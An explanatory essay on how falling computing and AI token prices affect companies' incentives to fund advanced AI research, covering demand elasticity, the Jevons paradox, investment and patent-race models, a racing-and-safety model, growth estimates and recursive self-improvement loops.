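# Market incentives to build advanced AI and the effect of falling computing prices

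## The question and the economics it rests on

Private companies build most of today's advanced artificial intelligence for profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge people and businesses to use their models, while cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers that run them. Investors finance this work because they expect it to earn far more than it costs. The price of computing keeps falling, as does the price of a given level of AI performance. Falling prices could speed up AI research by making experiments cheaper, or slow it by reducing the revenue that funds them.

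In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as data centres and chips), a record according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Yet the average price customers pay for AI fell by more than two-thirds in six months, from the late-May peak reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) to the 21 November reading of Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. Ordinarily, a collapse in a product's price is a reason to stop building factories for it. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the investment as resting on the premise that demand for AI computing is close to infinite, with businesses either paying more for smarter models or using so much more AI that the lower price will not matter.

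### The price of computing and the price of AI

"Cheaper AI" can refer to two prices. The price of computing, or compute, is what a company pays to own or rent the chips that do the processing, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The price of AI services is what customers pay for the answers those chips produce.

Compute is an input to research. When it gets cheaper, a company with a fixed research budget can run more experiments or train a larger model. AI services are the company's product, and when they get cheaper the company earns less on each answer. Unless customers buy enough additional answers to make up the difference, there is less money for the next round of research. (A biologist or a software firm that buys AI services for its own research is in the customer's position, and gains.)

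The two prices are connected because the same kinds of chips serve both research and customers. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026) studies blockchains using a model in which anyone with a chip can sell AI answers, and competition drives the price of an answer down to the cost of computing it. Any saving on compute then goes to customers. But a company with a better AI model than its rivals can keep part of the saving, at least until they catch up.

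The price of AI and the rent on GPUs don't always move together. In 2026 a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic and competition from cheaper open-source models pushed the price of AI down while GPU rents rose, as Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. In November alone, rents on three widely used Nvidia chips rose by between 4% and 11%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). This squeezes AI companies, which charge less for their product while paying more for computing. The squeeze may be easing, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. In any case, the rent on a particular chip is a poor guide to the long-run cost of computing. A new chip may rent for twice as much as an old one but do four times the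 work, which halves the price of a calculation.

### What an AI company sells

Companies meter AI use in tokens, fragments of text that are often parts of words, and usually quote prices per million tokens. Before selling access to a model, a company has to train it by running enormous amounts of data through it to set its internal parameters. Training is a fixed cost because it doesn't depend on how many customers the model ends up with. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference, and the marginal cost of inference is the cost of the chips and electricity needed for one more request.

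An information good is a product that is costly to create and cheap to copy, such as a film or a piece of software. If several sellers offer identical copies, each can profitably undercut the others until the price is close to the cost of making a copy. At that price, nobody recovers the cost of creating the product. Copyright, secrecy and a head start are ways to keep the price higher.

A trained model fits this description only in part. Its file costs almost nothing to copy, and when a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody may download, any company with suitable machines can run it and sell the answers. But each answer still uses compute. *The Headless Firm* (2026) treats the marginal cost of an AI agent's action as the cost of the compute it takes plus the expected cost of its mistakes, and argues that cheaper tokens lead users to ask for deeper reasoning,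 which takes more tokens. If tokens fall to a tenth of their old price and a task comes to need five times as many, the tokens for that task cost half as much as before.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to serve, and customers pay $3 per million tokens. The company keeps $2 per million tokens, so it must sell 500 trillion tokens to recover the training cost. If rivals push the price down to $2 and the serving cost stays the same, it must sell twice as many. At a price of $1, it never recovers the training cost, however many tokens it sells. Revenue alone therefore does not determine whether research is profitable.

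It also matters whether a price tracks the same product over time. A quality-adjusted price is the price of a fixed level of performance, so it falls when a company replaces its model with a more capable one at the same list price. The average price customers pay can fall even if no model has become cheaper, for example when people move from a $10 model to a $1 model. Silicon Data warns that its index moves with list prices, the mix of models in use and changes in the basket of models. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) separates the price of a fixed level of capability, which falls sharply every year, from the cost of using frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date.

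AI prices have fallen relative to other prices, which is different from general deflation. General deflation is a fall in the overall price level, normally with wages falling or stagnating too, and economists fear it because households postpone purchases and debts become harder to repay out of shrinking incomes. AI customers' incomes have not fallen, so they can buy more with the same money, while AI companies must still pay engineers, builders and electricity suppliers at the going rate. But falling AI prices can also make debts harder to repay. A firm that borrowed to build a data centre owes the same number of dollars whatever a token sells for, and according to Roytburg, Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of such bonds vulnerable if token prices do not keep up.

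### What a price cut does to revenue

Revenue is price times quantity, so the effect of a price cut depends on how many more units people buy. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, e: the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If e is the same at every price, quantity is proportional to P^(−e), where P is the price. Multiplying by P gives revenue:

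R = P × Q, which is proportional to P^(1 − e)

A price cut reduces revenue when e is below one, increases it when e is above one, and leaves it unchanged when e is exactly one, because the additional sales offset the lower price. For a 90% price cut, these differences in revenue are very large.

| Elasticity (e) | Quantity sold, relative to before | Revenue, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
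| 1 | 10 times | 1 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |

Actual price cuts are sometimes nearly this large. Roytburg reported that OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, so it needs to sell five times as many of that model's tokens to earn the same revenue.

A single company may gain from a price cut that harms the industry, because it takes customers from its rivals and its sales rise sharply even if total demand hardly does. If every company cuts its prices for this reason, they all end up charging less and keeping roughly their old market shares. The price elasticity of demand across the entire market is therefore what matters for the funding of AI research as a whole.

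Nobody has a settled estimate of that elasticity. For cloud computing, a neighbouring market, the estimates collected in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) fall on both sides of one. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya found 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, while more recent studies put the average between about 0.63 and 0.94, or near 0.5. Pass's model assumes that the elasticity of demand for inference is above one. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) calls the demand of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, virtually unbounded, on the grounds that more compute keeps giving better answers. But elasticity concerns what customers will pay for rather than how much compute models can use, and a customer may decide that a slightly better answer is not worth the money. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the corporate spending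 platform Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending fastest.

The price elasticity of demand for AI is hard to estimate from market data, as the figures for November 2026 show. EconoTimes reported that from October to November, paid token use rose 79%, the average price fell 39%, and spending rose only 8%. Taken at face value, the changes in use and price imply an elasticity of about 1.2. But AI use was already growing. If it would have risen 40% that month at unchanged prices, the price cut accounts for only a further 28%, and the elasticity is 0.5. The data therefore don't show whether the price cut raised or reduced revenue. Use of particular models from Tencent and DeepSeek also rose that month, so part of the fall in the average price may reflect a change in what people bought.

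### Jevons and the coal question

Optimists about AI investment often respond to worries about falling prices by citing the Jevons paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons was concerned that Britain would run out of cheap coal. Some of his contemporaries hoped that more efficient engines and furnaces would make the coal last longer, but in *The Coal Question* (1865) he dismissed this hope as "wholly a confusion of ideas".

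Jevons illustrated the argument with the blast furnace. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, making iron becomes more profitable. The profit attracts new capital, output rises, the price of iron falls, and demand grows. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that they burn more coal in total, although each uses less per ton of iron. His main example was Scotland, where coal use per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former level and total consumption then rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold. Jevons conceded that the effect might fail within a single trade, but he expected cheap iron to stimulate other industries that burned coal.

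The Jevons paradox occurs when more efficient use of a resource raises total use of it. Energy economists place it on the scale of the rebound effect, which Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, defines as one minus the ratio of actual to potential savings. At 0% rebound, all the potential savings are achieved. At 100% nothing is saved, and anything above 100% is the Jevons paradox, or "backfire".

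The same reasoning applies to AI hardware. Suppose engineers find a way to produce each token with a tenth of the hardware, and competition passes the entire saving on to customers. The price falls to a tenth, the number of tokens sold rises by a factor of 10^e, and total hardware use changes by a factor of 10^e ÷ 10, or 10^(e − 1). Revenue changes by the same factor, so the last column of the table gives both. With an elasticity of 0.5, hardware use falls by 68% instead of the potential 90%, a rebound of 24%. Total hardware use rises only when e exceeds one. If sellers keep some of the saving and the price falls only to a fifth, that threshold rises to about 1.4.

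When a price cut comes out of sellers' profit margins, each token needs as much hardware as before, so any increase in use requires more machines. At an elasticity of 0.5, such a cut of 90% more than triples the hardware required while revenue falls by two-thirds. A price war could therefore help explain why GPU rents rose as token prices fell in 2026, although customers also moved to smaller models, which need less hardware per token and would have reduced demand for GPUs.

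Growth in token use therefore does not show that spending has grown. Jevons was counting tons of coal, and his argument did not guarantee coal sellers' income. Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but Dubach observes that prices have fallen almost as fast and concludes that cheaper inference does not by itself increase AI revenue. Phillips reports that in Ramp's data on American businesses, token use rose in August and September 2026 while spending on tokens stayed flat.

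The paradox is also not a general law. For household uses such as driving and heating, Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville (2009), in *Empirical estimates of the direct rebound effect*, concluded that the direct rebound should generally be below 30%. They describe a field trial in which 98 participants received washing machines that used 48% less energy per wash, and the amount of clothing washed rose by 5.6%. Time accounts for 80–90% of the cost of doing laundry, so cheaper energy barely changed the total. Cheaper tokens may likewise add little to AI use wherever a person has to check the output, because tokens are then a small part of the cost of the work. Rebound across a whole economy can be much larger. Stern cites recent studies that put the total near 100%, but cautions that more research is needed to confirm them.

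### What each kind of evidence can show

Sorrell (2009), in *Jevons' Paradox revisited*, called the paradox extremely difficult to test. One reason is that causation can run both ways. Sorrell and colleagues note that people who expect to drive a lot buy efficient cars, so a link between efficiency and mileage does not prove that efficiency caused the driving. Similarly, an AI company that expects heavy use of its models has a reason to make them efficient.

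Economic models can show the conditions under which cheaper computing or cheaper AI would increase research, but the answer depends on quantities, such as the elasticity, that must come from other sources. Price indexes provide one of these, the speed of the price decline, but do not identify whether it came from better technology, thinner margins or a change in what customers buy. The history of earlier technologies covers decades, long enough to see whether an industry kept investing as its prices fell, but so much else changed in that time that the effect of price is hard to isolate. Statistical studies of innovation handle this problem better by comparing many firms or markets whose expected profits differed for reasons unrelated to their research. Most of these studies cover other industries, and how far their results apply to AI is a matter of judgement.

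Usage data come from the AI market itself and show the effect of a price cut within weeks, but they cover a short period and often only one platform's customers. Company accounts record what firms spent, but they seldom separate research from the cost of serving customers, and they cannot show what a firm would have spent at different prices. Investment depends on expected future profits, and the most direct evidence of those expectations is what executives and investors say and what they pay for shares. However, executives have an interest in sounding confident, and share prices also move with interest rates and investors' appetite for risk.

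## Models of how expected profit draws investment into AI

An investor who funds an AI company today is paying for profits that may arrive years later or not at all. To decide whether the price is right, the investor estimates the value AI would create each year and multiplies it by the share that sellers keep as profit. Dividing this yearly profit by the discount rate, the yearly return the investor requires, converts an endless stream of profit into a single sum in today's money. The investor then multiplies by the chance of success and subtracts the cost:

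Expected gain = p × (W × a × k) ÷ r − C

Here p is the chance of success, W the world's yearly wages, a the share of the work that AI does, k the share of the value that sellers keep, r the discount rate and C the cost.

Wages worldwide come to about $60 trillion a year, according to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. As an illustration, suppose AI comes to do 5% of the work these wages pay for, worth $3 trillion a year, and its sellers keep 10% of that value as profit, or $300 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the profits are worth $3 trillion today. With a 30% chance of success, their expected value is $900 billion, or $180 billion for each of five equal rivals. Each company should invest if it expects to spend less than that.

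The result doubles if any one of the shares or the chance of success doubles, or if the discount rate halves. The importance of each assumption therefore depends on how far it could plausibly be wrong. The ranges below are guesses, and each row changes one assumption while holding the others fixed.

| Assumption | In the illustration | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 10% | $450 billion (at 20%) | $1.8 trillion (at 5%) |
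| Chance of success | 30% | $300 billion (at 10%) | $2.7 trillion (at 90%) |
| Share of value sellers keep | 10% | $180 billion (at 2%) | $2.7 trillion (at 30%) |
| Share of work AI does | 5% | $180 billion (at 1%) | $9 trillion (at 50%) |

The share of work AI does affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 50. The high figure is the least reliable, because wages and prices would hardly stay the same if AI did half the work.

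The profits are also worth 61% less if they start ten years from now. If they start immediately but competition reduces them by 20% a year, their expected value falls from $900 billion to $300 billion.

Investors also don't have to commit all the money at the start. Suppose success would cost the industry $1.2 trillion. That exceeds the expected value of $900 billion (a 30% chance of $3 trillion in profits), so committing the whole amount at the start would lose money on average. But if the first $100 billion is enough to reveal whether the technology will succeed, the industry can spend the other $1.1 trillion only if it will. Success would then bring in $1.9 trillion more than the remaining spending, so the expected gain is 30% of $1.9 trillion, minus the first $100 billion, or $470 billion.

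Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* relies on this kind of step-by-step evidence. The largest AI developers' revenues had been growing two- to threefold a year, and if that continued they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, roughly matching the investment required. But revenue from current models is imperfect evidence of what future models will earn. The report also considers a scenario in which AI progress stalls and most returns come from serving models with capabilities close to existing ones, which would give investors little reason to pay for larger training runs.

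### How much of the value innovators keep

In the illustration, customers keep 90% of the value AI creates. The private return is what the investor gains, while the social return is what everyone gains, including customers and rivals. (Counting the full $3 trillion a year as a social gain assumes that people whose work AI takes over find something equally useful to do.)

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why the two returns differ so much in research. Research produces information, which is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay. Buyers can also resell cheap copies. Patents help only in part, because using an idea reveals some of it, employees take knowledge with them to new jobs, and no legal system could charge every later inventor for the clues an earlier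 discovery provided.

In economics, appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep. AI companies increase this share by selling a model's answers and keeping the model itself secret, so customers can try the product without learning how to make it. But rivals can still learn what is possible from a successful model, and its developers can leave for another company.

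Arrow gave two further reasons to expect too little private research. The first is that research is risky, and insuring a project against failure would weaken the incentive to make it succeed. The best remedy he found within private enterprise was a large corporation running many projects, each small compared with its revenue. Frontier AI doesn't fit that description well, because so much of the money goes into a few enormous projects. The second reason is that any number of people can use the same information without using it up. Charging for it discourages some of them from using it, but the inventor earns nothing if it is free. Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers.

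Even an inventor with a perfect patent may find a major invention unprofitable. In Arrow's model, the inventor of a cheaper production method charges a royalty to a competitive industry. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make:

- A new method cuts the cost to $40. The inventor charges a royalty of $20 on each of 40 units and earns $800. The price stays at $60, so the inventor gets the entire gain.
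- A new method cuts the cost to $10. The inventor does best by letting the price fall to $55, selling 45 units and earning $2,025. Customers gain another $212.50 from the lower price.

If the second method cost $2,150 to invent, it would be worth inventing for society but not for the inventor. This matters for AI because its advocates expect it to be a major invention. (Arrow also showed that a monopolist gains less from inventing than a newcomer would, because the new product replaces profits it already has.)

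Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated the share of the gains from innovation that innovators keep in the American economy. When a new technique lowers production costs, firms may keep the saving as profit or pass it on through lower prices because of competition. Nordhaus therefore compared productivity growth with prices and profits over several decades to infer who received the gain. He concluded that innovators capture only a minuscule fraction of the social return.

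In an earlier version, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus put that fraction at about 2.2% for 1948 to 2001. Innovators started with about 7% of the social gain, and competition eroded their share by around 20% a year. At a 10% discount rate, the present value of their profits is 7% × 10 ÷ (10 + 20), or 2.3% of the social gain, close to his figure. These numbers reduce the expected value in the AI illustration from $900 billion to $210 billion, or $42 billion for each rival.

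The estimate is an average over all productivity growth, some of which came from public research or from improvements that nobody tried to sell. A company with secret technology and few competitors might keep far more. Still, an investor who assumes that AI companies will keep 10% of the value indefinitely expects them to do several times better than the average innovator.

### Races for a single prize

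In Arrow's model, firms spend too little on research because other people share the benefits. But firms racing for the same prize can spend too much, because part of each firm's gain comes at the others' expense.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm invests at the start. A larger investment raises a firm's chance of making the discovery at any given moment, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm wants to beat its rivals, but society gains nothing when one firm makes a discovery that another was about to make. Loury found that a fixed number of firms would each invest more than was best for society, and that too many firms might enter. *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) also found that competition for a patent could lead to excessive research. If entry is free, firms keep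 joining until none expects a profit. In the AI illustration, they would together spend the entire $900 billion, even if one company could have done the work for $200 billion.

These results depend on the prize being close to the discovery's full social value. If the winner receives V and society gains S, Loury's set-up implies that extra research is worth more to the firm than to society when:

V ÷ S > r ÷ (r + a)

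In this formula, r is the discount rate and a is the combined yearly rate at which the firm's rivals would make the discovery. With a discount rate of 10% and four rivals that each succeed at a rate of 10% a year, the threshold is 20%. If the winner keeps 10% of the value, as in the illustration, firms spend too little. But if each rival succeeds at a rate of 25% a year, the threshold drops to 9%, and firms spend too much with the same 10% share. When a rival is likely to make the discovery soon, more spending brings it forward only slightly but may still decide who wins.

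Harm to third parties makes overspending more likely by reducing S. The economist Ben Golub, reviewing a model of AI investment for Epoch AI, noted that AI research spreads useful knowledge but could also cause political instability or a loss of control over weapons, and that the companies consider neither the benefit nor the harms. He therefore thought it wasn't obvious that too little research takes place. He also suggested that markets where the winner takes nearly everything could act like a subsidy, because some firms overinvest early to strengthen their claim on monopoly profits.

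AI fits the patent-race models only loosely, since no patent gives the winner the whole market. One would expect a price war like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 when several companies have similar products. Racing makes more sense if companies expect a lead to last, for instance because a better model helps its owner build the next one faster than rivals can.

### Racing and safety

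Companies can also try to win a race by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

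A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But it would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ n, and in that case the reduction in safety adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting safety when the two effects balance:

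s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity between them reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because differences in capability then matter more and skimping on safety is less likely to decide who wins.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
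|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams taking risks. For example, at μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

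The percentages are not estimates of real risk, because the model leaves out regulators and customers who avoid unsafe products, and assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit. It also does not explain how much teams invest, since they receive their capability by chance. But it shows that extra competition may make a disaster more likely even while improving an AI product and lowering its price, a harm that a comparison of private and social returns can easily miss. Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity through trust and joint projects, and in most situations merging teams.

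### How large the prize could be

Economic models differ widely on how much AI will add to the economy, and *GATE* (2025), a simulation by Epoch AI, gives one of the higher estimates. In it, spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms. More compute for training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and more compute for inference adds "digital workers" to perform them. The economy then reinvests part of the extra output in AI. Growth is slowed by diminishing returns to research, the cost of expanding chip production quickly, and bottlenecks in tasks that still need people.

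With its default settings, the GATE model puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, according to Potlogea and Ho (2025) in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts actual investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. GATE's figure is so high because delay is expensive. Potlogea and Ho estimate the world's labour compensation at around $50 trillion a year, so if AI could take over most of that work, having it one year sooner might be worth tens of trillions of dollars.

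However, GATE assumes that a benevolent planner chooses investment to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time, so it does not forecast what profit-seeking companies would do. The planner counts benefits to customers that a company would ignore because it cannot charge for them. In the earlier illustration, the expected social value is $9 trillion and the expected private value is a tenth of that, so a planner would approve many projects that investors would reject.

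GATE has an optional setting in which developers capture only some of the benefits of their research, but Potlogea and Ho found that turning it on barely changed initial investment. One possible reason is that the setting lowers the return on research, while much of the spending goes on chips and data centres. Uncertainty had a larger effect. When they also assumed a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending.

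Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the gap. They suggested that investors might fear regulation or heavy taxes, or might see flaws in the model. They took their results as some evidence, to be weighed against AI's possible harms, that the world invests too little in AI. GATE's default forecast that the world economy would grow 23% in 2027 is a reason for caution. It astonished the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, and Potlogea and Ho themselves called it extremely unlikely. In the launch announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the developers advised against treating the results as precise predictions.

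In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by only 0.66% over ten years. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, according to which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the size of the saving times that part's share of the economy. Existing studies suggested that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Acemoglu put the average cost saving on these tasks at about 14.4%, and multiplying the two percentages gives 0.66%. Allowing for the accompanying investment, he estimated that GDP would rise by 1.1% to 1.6%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. He suspected that even this was too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

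Different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do explain only a small part of the gap between Acemoglu's and GATE's results. In GATE, the economy can grow more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Replacing 4.6% with 30% in Acemoglu's formula raises the productivity gain to only 4.3% over the decade.

The larger difference is what happens after AI learns a task. In Acemoglu's formula, the task becomes somewhat cheaper. In GATE, companies can keep adding chips until they have as many digital workers as they want, and the people who used to do the task can move to other work. Suppose all tasks matter equally and AI does 30% of them in unlimited quantities. Under GATE's default assumption about how much a shortage of labour in some tasks limits total output, effective labour rises to about 2.5 times its former level if the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and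 to 1.7 times if they don't.

GATE also assumes that AI can eventually do any task given enough compute and research, whereas Acemoglu estimated the effect of a limited set of uses over ten years. His approach suits small changes and would miss much of the effect if AI could replace most workers. GATE would overstate the gains if limited robotics, regulation or slow adoption held AI back. Golub also questioned GATE's assumption that how well AI can substitute for people is fixed, since this is likely to change as AI improves.

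Critics have also objected to what Acemoglu left out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an online reply, begins with the four ways he said AI could affect productivity. His main estimate covers two of them, automating tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep, but leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do and the creation of new tasks. Acemoglu's answer, as MIT reported, was that nobody yet knows where new tasks will come from. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, kept his formula but drew on a wider range of studies for its inputs. Their median estimate was a productivity gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his.

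Which estimate is right could be enough to determine whether today's investment makes sense. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so Acemoglu's 0.66% would be worth $660 billion a year if it applied worldwide. If AI companies kept 10% of that, or $66 billion a year, and the full gain arrived immediately, their future profits would be worth $660 billion today. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would spend that much in a little over nine months at their late-2026 rate of capital expenditure, although not all of it goes into AI. Under the same assumptions, Aghion and Bunel's median estimate would make the future profits worth about $7 trillion today.

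## Models of cheaper computing as an input to research

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that competition forces companies to keep improving computers. A company that stops loses customers to its rivals, and each small improvement pays for itself, so progress needs no overall plan. He thought that only ending capitalism and competition altogether could halt it.

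Kurzweil also thought that falling prices would not hurt the industry, because people always want more. He cited the semiconductor industry, whose revenue had grown by 17% a year for half a century while its prices fell by 40–50% a year. The quantity sold must therefore have roughly doubled every year. If falling prices caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand was about 1.2 to 1.3. But incomes also grew, and engineers found new uses for chips. If those changes alone would have raised revenue by 17% a year, the elasticity was exactly one and the price cuts added nothing to revenue.

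The argument has four premises: companies keep competing on performance, engineers keep finding affordable improvements, purchases grow faster than prices fall, and enough of the revenue goes into research. All four are empirical, and any of them could stop being true. Even people with unlimited wants may prefer to spend the money they save on cheaper computers on something else. According to Epoch AI, computing's share of GDP rose to about 1% by 2000 and then declined, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Improvements have also become harder to find, and chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same pace.

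Kurzweil wrote about computing as a product. AI developers buy it as an input, so a fall in its price can help them even when it hurts chipmakers.

### More research for the same money

Research effort grows when spending grows or when research inputs get cheaper. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure this growth by subtracting the growth in input prices, weighted by each input's share of the budget, from the growth in spending. They note that compute prices fall rapidly while wages do not.

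Suppose a company spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute and one-third on staff. Over a year, compute gets 30% cheaper and salaries rise 5%. If the company keeps dividing its budget in the same way, the same money pays for 25% more research:

(1 ÷ 0.7)^(2/3) ÷ 1.05^(1/3) = 1.25

After ten years of such price declines, the same budget would buy about nine times as much research. This estimate assumes that extra compute can make up for a shortage of researchers. If every experiment instead requires a fixed amount of compute and researchers' time, the gain over ten years is only 1.8 times, because salaries grow to 97% of the cost.

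*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how easily AI companies can substitute between compute and employees, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages was associated with a 2.6% rise in compute per employee, which suggests that companies can easily use one in place of the other.

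However, the companies also had reason to buy more compute because their best models were growing, so a realistic experiment needed more of it. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for model size, their estimate dropped to about zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions. Each calculation had become much cheaper, but the price of an experiment close to the size of the best models had risen faster than wages. The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There were only 27 observations, and for lack of better figures Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute.

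Cheaper compute also makes new projects worth doing. Suppose a project needs $3 million of staff time and $10 million of compute, and would bring in $8 million. The company would lose $5 million, so it doesn't start the project. If compute becomes 60% cheaper, the project costs $7 million and makes a profit of $1 million. Whether total spending on research compute rises depends on how many such projects there are.

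Epoch AI expects AI to gain many more useful abilities. Better algorithms act like a price cut. They raise the performance a company can expect from a large training run, which makes large runs more attractive. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. But if AI stopped gaining useful new abilities and everyone already had a good chatbot, a method that halved the compute required would mostly lead companies to buy less compute.

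### When AI does part of the research

AI can also do some of the research. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when reaching a given level of capability takes less training compute. If AI improves the algorithms, the same chips can run more or better AI systems that do research, and these improve the algorithms further.

Ideas tend to get harder to find, which works against this loop. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling efficiency doubles the speed of research. The time later doublings take then depends on how many times efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if the first takes a year.

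| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of total research | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the first row, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the one before. Research is only twice as fast after each doubling, so the next doubling takes twice as long and progress slows. In the last row, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research as the one before, so progress speeds up. Under the formula, infinitely many doublings would then occur within 41 months, so in practice some limit that the model leaves out would stop the speedup first.

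When the loop fades, progress can continue, but AI alone cannot keep up the pace, so companies must keep adding researchers or compute. A steady fall in the price of compute lets them add more of it without a larger budget.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) considers the more realistic case in which AI can do only some research tasks. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people, AI must quickly learn new tasks and also get cheaper to run at the tasks it can already do. Unless it learns new tasks, the ones that still need people will limit overall progress. But as it learns them, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, which is why AI must also get cheaper to run.

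Each kind of progress needs a return above one, as in the table. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and acceleration sustained itself in 49% of his simulations. The biggest uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated how strong the loop is now, measuring AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if AI had made research four times as productive over that range, as Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, the gain would be only 9% per point.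 Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, but they expected the gain per point to be rising.

These results are compatible, because Tadepalli's condition concerns the loop's eventual behavior as AI takes over more tasks. Neither study rules out a shortage of compute for experiments, which Tadepalli's model does not include. If researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, millions of AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that long training runs could limit the pace regardless of the number of researchers.

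### Loops through revenue and chips

More revenue could relieve a shortage of compute. Better AI attracts more customers and investors, whose money buys more compute to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model but do not estimate its strength. With their other figures, the research loop has about 60% of the strength needed to sustain acceleration. Their formula implies that the revenue loop would supply the rest if each point on the index raised spending on training compute by about 6%.

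This condition requires only a 2.8-fold increase over 16 points, and AI companies' revenues have been growing about threefold a year. But better models did not cause all of that growth, data centres take years to build, and chips get more expensive when every company tries to buy them at once. Falling AI prices could also break the loop if competition forces companies to pass on the whole benefit of a better model to customers.

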